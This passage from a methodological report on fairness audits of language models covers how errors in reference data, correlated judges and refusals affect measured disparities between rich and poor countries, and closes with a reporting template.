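AGORA also assumes that judges' errors are independent. Ahn found that AGORA still beat the average in 96% of the panels that included two models from the same family. But shared errors affect the average too, so this doesn't show that the estimated reliabilities are correct. Ahn warns that the method "inherits biases that all judges share".

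Such a bias would matter most in a comparison between languages. If every judge rates good answers in Yorùbá one point too low, AGORA can't separate strict judging from bad answers. Fitting each language separately doesn't solve this, because AGORA fixes the average hidden quality at zero in each fit, so the hidden scales of two languages aren't comparable. Converting them back to the 1–5 scale reintroduces the judges' strictness. An auditor needs human ratings in both languages to separate strictness from answer quality.

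### Numbers cut into categories

Turning a number into a yes/no question to use Dawid-Skene, for example by asking whether a country's poverty rate is above 30%, creates shared errors even among independent sources. Suppose each source's figure has a standard error of 3 points. If a country's true rate is 31%, each source puts it on the wrong side of 30% about 37% of the time, but if the true rate is 40%, this almost never happens. If half the countries have a true rate of 31% and half have 40%, each source is wrong 18% of the time, and two sources are both wrong on 6.8% of countries, twice the 3.4% expected if their errors were independent.

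The extra agreement looks like accuracy in the fit, so the estimated error rates are too low. This bias is largest for a subgroup with many countries near the cutoff. The three-source formulas for numerical data avoid it, so an auditor should keep the original figures if the sources publish them.

### Running the fit in an audit

An auditor with at least three sources for each subgroup can proceed as follows:

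1. **Trace each source's data.** Merge sources that rely on the same census, survey or list.
2. **Leave the audited model out.** As with numbers, the exception is a model that could not have learned any of the other sources. Use the fitted error rates to correct the model's score.
3. **Fit each subgroup separately.** Require every source to be better than chance, and try several starting points.
4. **Measure the uncertainty.** Use the same bootstrap by country as for numeric sources, and repeat the whole fit a few hundred times. If the error rates vary widely between repeats, pool the subgroup with others of similar data quality.
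5. **Compare the result with a re-checked sample.** Even 100 checked items per subgroup can expose a serious failure. If the fit gives the reference a 5% error rate for poor countries and the checkers find 20 wrong labels among 100, the sources probably share mistakes there, and the auditor should use the checked rate.

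## Bounding the disparity and stating what a fairness audit has shown

Sometimes no better source exists for checking the reference data, and the other databases copy too much from one another to help estimate its error. An auditor can often still set an upper bound on that error, for example from the size of past revisions in similar countries. That bound is enough to calculate the smallest and largest error the model could have.

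### The smallest and largest possible model error

Since the gap equals the model error minus the reference error, the model error equals the gap plus the reference error:

e_M = gap + e_R

Let x, g and r be the RMS sizes of the model error, the gap and the reference error. Squaring both sides and averaging over countries gives

x² = g² + r² + 2 × mean(gap × e_R)

The auditor can't observe the last average, but it always lies between −g × r and +g × r (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). At these two extremes the right-hand side becomes (g − r)² and (g + r)², so

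|g − r| ≤ x ≤ g + r

In the running example, the gap between the model and the reference is 10.2% for rich countries and 22.4% for poor ones, and the reference errs by 2% and 20%. The model's error is therefore between 8.2% and 12.2% for rich countries and between 2.4% and 42.4% for poor ones. Its error for poor countries could be anywhere from about a fifth to about five times its error for rich ones. In percentage points, that ranges from 9.8 lower to 34.2 higher.

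The model's error reaches 42.4% if the model and the reference always err in the same direction, so that when a published figure is 20% too high, the model's answer is 42.4% too high. It falls to 2.4% if they always err in opposite directions. Real errors won't be this consistent, and the true value is probably well inside the range, but narrowing the range requires an assumption. The limits also hold if 2% and 20% are only ceilings, because a smaller reference error gives a narrower range within them.

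| What the auditor assumes | Model error, rich | Model error, poor | Poor minus rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference error is at most 2% and 20% | 8.2–12.2% | 2.4–42.4% | −9.8 to +34.2 points |
| Also, the two errors don't tend to go in opposite directions | 10.0–12.2% | 10.0–42.4% | −2.2 to +32.4 |
| Also, the two errors are unrelated | 10.0–10.2% | 10.0–22.4% | −0.2 to +12.4 |
| Also, reference error is exactly 2% and 20% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |

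The assumption in the second row is reasonable for many audits, because a model that has learned from published figures will tend to share their mistakes. The assumption in the third row is doubtful for the same reason. The conclusion in the last row, that the model is equally good for both groups, requires every assumption in the table.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) covers a related problem, in which the auditor doesn't know which group each person belongs to. It calls all the disparities that fit the data and the assumptions the "partial identification set". Strong assumptions shrink this set but are often wrong, according to the paper. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions and then adding more, so the analyst can see which ones drive the result. Ranges can widen very fast. When they allowed for up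 to 5% wrong labels and 5% of people missing from the data in a standard income dataset, the largest possible difference in error rates between groups reached its theoretical maximum.

The bound is simpler for right-or-wrong scores, because one wrong label can change the mark of only one answer. The true accuracy therefore differs from the score by at most the label error rate. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a score of 78% means the true accuracy is between 63% and 93%. If 2% are wrong, a score of 88.4% means it is between 86.4% and 90.4%.

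Fogliato and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind for the COMPAS reoffending score. They measured how often the score ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For white defendants the measured value was about 0.69. If 5% of white defendants reoffended without an arrest, the true value could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, and if 12% did, anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

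### The break-even reference error

An auditor who can't defend any particular ceiling can calculate how large the reference error would have to be to erase the disparity. If the two errors are unrelated, the model is equally accurate for both groups when the reference error for poor countries is

√(g_poor² − g_rich² + r_rich²) = √(500 − 104 + 4) = 20%

The next step is to compare this number with evidence about actual errors. An RMS error of 20% doesn't require every figure to be 20% wrong. If a quarter of the figures are off by 40% and the rest are exact, the RMS error is also 20%. In general, if only a share w of the figures is bad, those figures must be off by 20% / √w. This makes it possible to use the quality ratings:

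| Share of poor countries' figures rated weak | RMS error those figures need in order to erase the disparity |
|---|---|
| 8% | 71% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 45% | 30% |
| 100% | 20% |

If only 8% of the figures are weak, reference error is a very unlikely explanation for the disparity. If 45% are weak, its plausibility depends on the indicator. An error of 30% isn't plausible at all for women's seats in parliament, but it is for GDP in countries with old base years. Rebasing has shown old GDP figures to be 20% to 47% too low, although those are the revisions that attracted attention.

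If the model shares the reference data's mistakes, for example because it learned from them, the reference error must be larger to explain the whole disparity. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors in poor countries, the break-even reference error there is about 26%.

However the errors are related, the direction of the disparity is certain if the two groups' reference errors add up to less than the difference between their gaps, because their ranges then can't overlap. That difference is 12.2 points here, so if the reference error is 2% for rich countries, it can be up to about 10% for poor ones.

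| Reference error, poor countries | What the running example shows |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | The model is less accurate for poor countries |
| 10% to about 19% | The same, unless model and reference tend to err in opposite directions |
| Above about 19% | The direction is open |

Fogliato and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on two court datasets. They tested calibration, which requires that people with the same risk score reoffend equally often whatever their race. COMPAS passed, but it would have failed if 20 white defendants, all with a score of 8 out of 10, had reoffended without being arrested. When the researchers required the hidden cases to be spread over several scores, 30 were enough to make it fail. A second tool, which they built on Pennsylvania sentencing data, clearly failed. It could have passed if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders in the data had reoffended unnoticed,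 or 6.9% of all white reoffenders. These figures assume that the hidden cases fall where they would change the result most. Randomly placed cases would have less effect, but a passing result can still be as sensitive to hidden reoffending as a failing one.

### False alarm and false reassurance

A false alarm is a reported disparity that the model doesn't have, as in world A, where only the reference was worse for poor countries. False reassurance is a real disparity that the audit misses, as in world C, where the model repeated poor countries' wrong figures.

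Peter and colleagues traced GPT-5's apparent weakness at mathematics in French to faulty questions and marking. Reading French number formats correctly recovered 10 points, and repairing the questions recovered another 8.4. Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 91.2% after the repairs, mainly because the original marking program couldn't read Bengali numerals. Other researchers had already built extra training data to close the language gap on this benchmark, though for older models, whose gap may well have been mostly real.

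A false alarm creates unnecessary work for the developer and can also harm users. Suppose a developer responds to world A by training the model on poor countries' published figures until it repeats them. The measured gap for those countries would fall from 22.4% to zero, which would look like a complete success in the next audit, but the model's actual error would rise from 10% to 20%.

Nearly all the harm from false reassurance falls on the people who rely on the answers, such as a health planner who orders too few vaccines. They rarely read audits, and the official figure they might check the answers against contains the same mistake.

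The group with the worse reference data isn't always the one that is harmed. Wang and colleagues construct an example in which all of group A's labels are correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. A classifier required to find the same share of positive cases in each group appears to find 50% in both, but measured against the true labels, it finds 67% in group B and 50% in group A. Translated tests can also understate or overstate a model's ability. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* cites one study in which mistranslations lowered GPT-4's accuracy in Spanish by 6% to 13%, and another which found that machine-translated tests may overstate ability, especially in languages with little training text.

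Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose separate statistical tests for guarding against the two mistakes. The auditor first fixes a tolerance, the largest disparity that would be acceptable. A test for certifying a violation keeps the chance of a false declaration below a set level, such as 5%. Tests for screening allow more false alarms near the tolerance in order to miss fewer real violations. These tests deal with sampling error and treat the labels as correct, but the same reasoning works with bounds:

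- If the whole range of possible disparities is above the tolerance, the auditor can declare a violation.
- If the whole range is within the tolerance, the auditor can clear the model.
- If the tolerance falls inside the range, the result is unresolved, and someone who is screening for problems should still raise it.

With a tolerance of 5 points, the running example is unresolved, because the range is −9.8 to +34.2. A regulator should wait until the entire range is above the tolerance before imposing a fine. A developer checking its own model before release should treat the upper end as a warning, because a company can dispute a false alarm, but users harmed by false reassurance may never find out.

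### What the remedies do to the countries with the worst data

The simplest remedy, dropping countries with weak statistics, can hide a disparity. Suppose that 10 of 25 poor countries have good statistics, and that the model's RMS error is 10% on them and 30% on the other 15. Its RMS error for the whole group is 24%. If the auditor drops the 15, the group's error falls to 10%, the same as for rich countries, and the auditor finds equal accuracy because the excluded countries are the ones where the model's error is larger.

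New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its rules let auditors exclude any demographic category with less than 2% of the data (Tomar, 2025, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*). Benchmarks can exclude places even without such a rule. Almeida and colleagues could not include regions for which Wikipedia has too few pages that look back on a year's events. SimpleQA, a widely used OpenAI test, consists of short questions with one undisputed answer. According to *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), only 362 of its 4,326 questions (8.4%) concern the Global South. Of those, 128 are about Colombia, and the other 234 make up 5.4% of the test.

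Down-weighting less accurate reference figures can have almost the same effect as excluding them. Statisticians often weight each figure by one over its squared error, which is sensible for estimating a single average. In the running example, this makes a figure with a 2% error count 100 times as much as one with a 20% error. With 60 rich and 25 poor countries, the poor countries together get 0.4% of the weight. The model's overall gap is 10.3%, and it would rise only to 12.0% if the model's answers for every poor country were off by 100%.

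Unequal numbers of questions also act as weights. In *ListQA*, 78% of the questions are about North America, so the models' low scores on African and Asian content hardly affect the overall score. Down-weighting weak figures *within* the poor group and then comparing the groups does less harm, but the group's score will still mostly describe the poor countries with the best statistical offices.

Scoring only well-measured indicators keeps every country in the audit and is a good test of whether a disparity is real. It can't replace the full audit, because some of the most important facts, such as poverty and maternal mortality, are among the hardest to measure in poor countries. Claude Opus 5's answers on African statistics showed that it did not know Africa well, but Afolabi and colleagues point out that a benchmark of capitals, leaders and landmarks would lead to the conclusion that models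 do.

Publishing a range for each group leaves no country out and doesn't overstate the quality of the data. But a range from 2.4% to 42.4% is easy to ignore or misuse, since a company can quote the lower end and a campaigner the upper end. An auditor can help by printing the measured gap, the break-even error and the reason for the width next to the range. On balance, an auditor should include every country, publish the ranges, and report the score on well-measured indicators separately.

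### Refusals and missing references

A model that declines to answer can't be wrong, and audits differ in how they count this. In Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, three models judged 600 news statements from six regions as true, false or unclear, first from memory and then with a tool for reading Wikipedia. The researchers scored "unclear" as wrong. Their published counts also allow a separate calculation of how often the models were right when they committed to an answer:

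| Model | Setting | Score with "unclear" as wrong | Share answered true or false | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | From memory | 65.0% | 69.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | With Wikipedia | 32.8% | 34.0% | 96.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | From memory | 84.8% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With Wikipedia | 48.5% | 52.5% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | From memory | 82.2% | 98.8% | 83.1% |
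| Llama 3.3 | With Wikipedia | 80.2% | 96.0% | 83.5% |

GPT-4o's score halved when it could use Wikipedia, although the answers it gave became slightly more accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 points higher on statements from the Global North than on those from the Global South when it answered from memory, and 29 points higher with Wikipedia. With Wikipedia, it failed on 198 of the 300 statements from the South and 111 of the 300 from the North, a difference of 87. It gave only 24 wrong answers in total, so at least 63 of those 87 failures must come from extra "unclear" replies. That is still a disparity, since users in the South get less help, but unclear replies and false answers do different kinds of harm and need different remedies.

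In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked Llama-3 8B, a small open model, for eight measures of AI activity, such as patents and private investment, in each of 213 countries and territories, a total of 1,704 questions. The model replied that it didn't have the data in 44.0% of cases, gave a number in 11.4%, and in most of the rest wrote generally about the country or the topic. Hung concludes that information gaps disproportionately affect lower-income countries.

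The audit provides weak evidence for that conclusion. It counted any number as a factual answer without comparing it with the reference dataset, so a country for which the model made up figures would appear well known. The questions also asked for 2025 values, although Meta released Llama 3 in 2024. The right reply was therefore that it had no data, and the model may have responded best for the countries where it refused most often. Hung acknowledges both limitations.

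The ranking of countries is fragile too. Each country got only eight questions, so a single reply changes its rate by 12.5 points. Angola is among the 30 countries with the most refusals and the 20 with the most numerical answers. Ten of the 30 countries with the most refusals are in Sub-Saharan Africa, where an even spread would put about seven, and the 30 also include Bulgaria, Cyprus and Latvia.

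An auditor can avoid these problems by reporting the refusal rate and the accuracy of the answers given separately for each group. The report should also name the countries without a reference. The auditor can't score the model's answers for these countries, but can record whether it responds that no reliable figure exists or gives an exact number without a caveat. The audit can also include questions that a model ought to refuse, such as the false-premise questions in *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of reasoning about places. Four models rejected between 62% and 84% of these when they could retrieve facts from a structured database.

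References can also be shorter for some groups without being wrong or missing. In MultiGlobeQA, the median reference text for questions about high-income regions is 1.4 times as long as the median for low-income regions. In one test, eight of nine models did better on high-income regions, by up to 5.8 points, but the benchmark can't show whether the models knew those regions better or just had more text to read.

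### When bad data become an excuse

This caution is dangerous because reference error is never fully known and poor countries nearly always have worse statistics, so a company that dislikes an audit's result can always object to the data. The objection will be most convincing for the countries with the least text online and the fewest surveys, which are also where a model is most likely to perform badly. If auditors accept it without an estimate of how large the reference error could be, they can never establish a disparity that affects the worst-documented countries.

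Auditors shouldn't drop the caveats, because that would bring back the false alarms. But they can ask anyone who makes the objection how large the reference error would have to be to explain the disparity, and whether there is any evidence of an error that size.

The WorldBench audit's error score has the same kind of bound as the RMS gap. For the models to have been equally accurate about the true averages for 2020 to 2022, the World Bank's average errors for high-income and low-income countries would have to add up to at least 0.134, the difference between the models' average errors for the two groups. If the rich countries' figures were perfect, the poor countries' figures would typically have to be 13% too low or 15% too high across all 11 indicators, including population, farmland and seats in parliament. Every error would also have to fall in the direction that makes the models look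 worst. This is possible, because some of the indicators are very badly measured, but unlikely. The disparity is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

Anyone who dismisses an unfavorable audit result because the reference data is poor should be equally suspicious of a favorable result from the same data. For example, a company that advertises equal scores across subgroups on a benchmark can't consistently reject that benchmark when the scores differ.

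Errors in the reference data are unlikely to explain some disparities, which are too large or too well documented. When Coelho and colleagues gave the models the news article behind each statement, accuracy was at least 97.7% for the Global South and 99.0% for the Global North. The labels therefore match the articles in both groups, so labelling mistakes can't explain the gap of 14 to 19 points when the models answered from memory, unless the articles themselves were wrong. Reference errors are also an unlikely explanation for the gap that Afolabi and colleagues found between Nigeria and the United Kingdom, because an implausible number of reference answers would have to be wrong. They suspect that models miss African statistics because of the form the figures are in, not because the figures don't exist. If so, developers could address the problem without waiting for better surveys.

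The objection can also be tested cheaply. Re-checking about 200 figures per group would often show how inaccurate the reference is, at least where a better source exists. A developer that can afford to train a large model can afford this check, so it is reasonable to expect a developer that raises the objection to pay for it.

### A reporting template

Tomar proposes a disclosure standard for fairness audits with nine fields, grouped under what the audit compared, what the comparison is worth and who bears the burden. One field is for the result of running the audit again. In Tomar's experiments, hiding some people's race and sex changed which method the audit recommended in 37.3% of cases, while rerunning the audit with complete data changed it in 53.8%. Without the rerun, the first figure would look more alarming. The standard hasn't yet been tested with regulators or other readers, and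 none of its fields covers errors in the answer key, so the template below adds fields for these errors. Like the rest of the running example, the numbers of countries, the refusals and the rerun are invented.

| Field | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Target | True value of GDP in 2022, at current prices |
| Reference | World Bank, World Development Indicators, as updated on 28 January 2025 |
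| Coverage | 60 rich countries, all scored. 28 poor countries, of which 25 scored, 2 refused by the model and 1 without a published figure, all three listed by name |
| Reference quality | Rated weak: 2 of 60 for rich countries, 14 of 25 for poor ones |
| Measured RMS gap | 10.2% rich (95% interval 8–12%), 22.4% poor (16–29%) |
| Same questions asked again | 10.4% rich, 21.9% poor |
| Reference error | At most 2% rich and 20% poor, judged from later revisions of similar series. Nobody re-checked the figures |
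| Shared error | Not measured. The model has probably seen earlier editions |
| Correction | If the errors are unrelated and the ceilings are exact, 10% in both groups. Reported as one scenario |
| Range of model error | 8.2–12.2% rich, 2.4–42.4% poor. With sampling error, about 6–14% and 0–49% |
| Break-even | A reference error of about 20% for poor countries erases the disparity if errors are unrelated. Below 10%, the direction is certain apart from sampling error |
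| Supported claim | "The model's answers are further from the World Bank's published GDP figures for poor countries than for rich ones." |
| Unsupported claims | "The model is less accurate about poor countries' GDP." "The model is equally accurate for both." |
| Use of the result | A warning to users in poor countries. No grounds for training the model on the published figures |

Better evidence on the reference data would support a stronger claim. If the gaps were the same but reference error for poor countries were known to be at most 8%, the model's error there would be between 14.4% and 30.4%, above the 12.2% limit for rich countries. Sampling error aside, the auditor could then write that the model is less accurate about poor countries' GDP, by between 2 and 22 percentage points.
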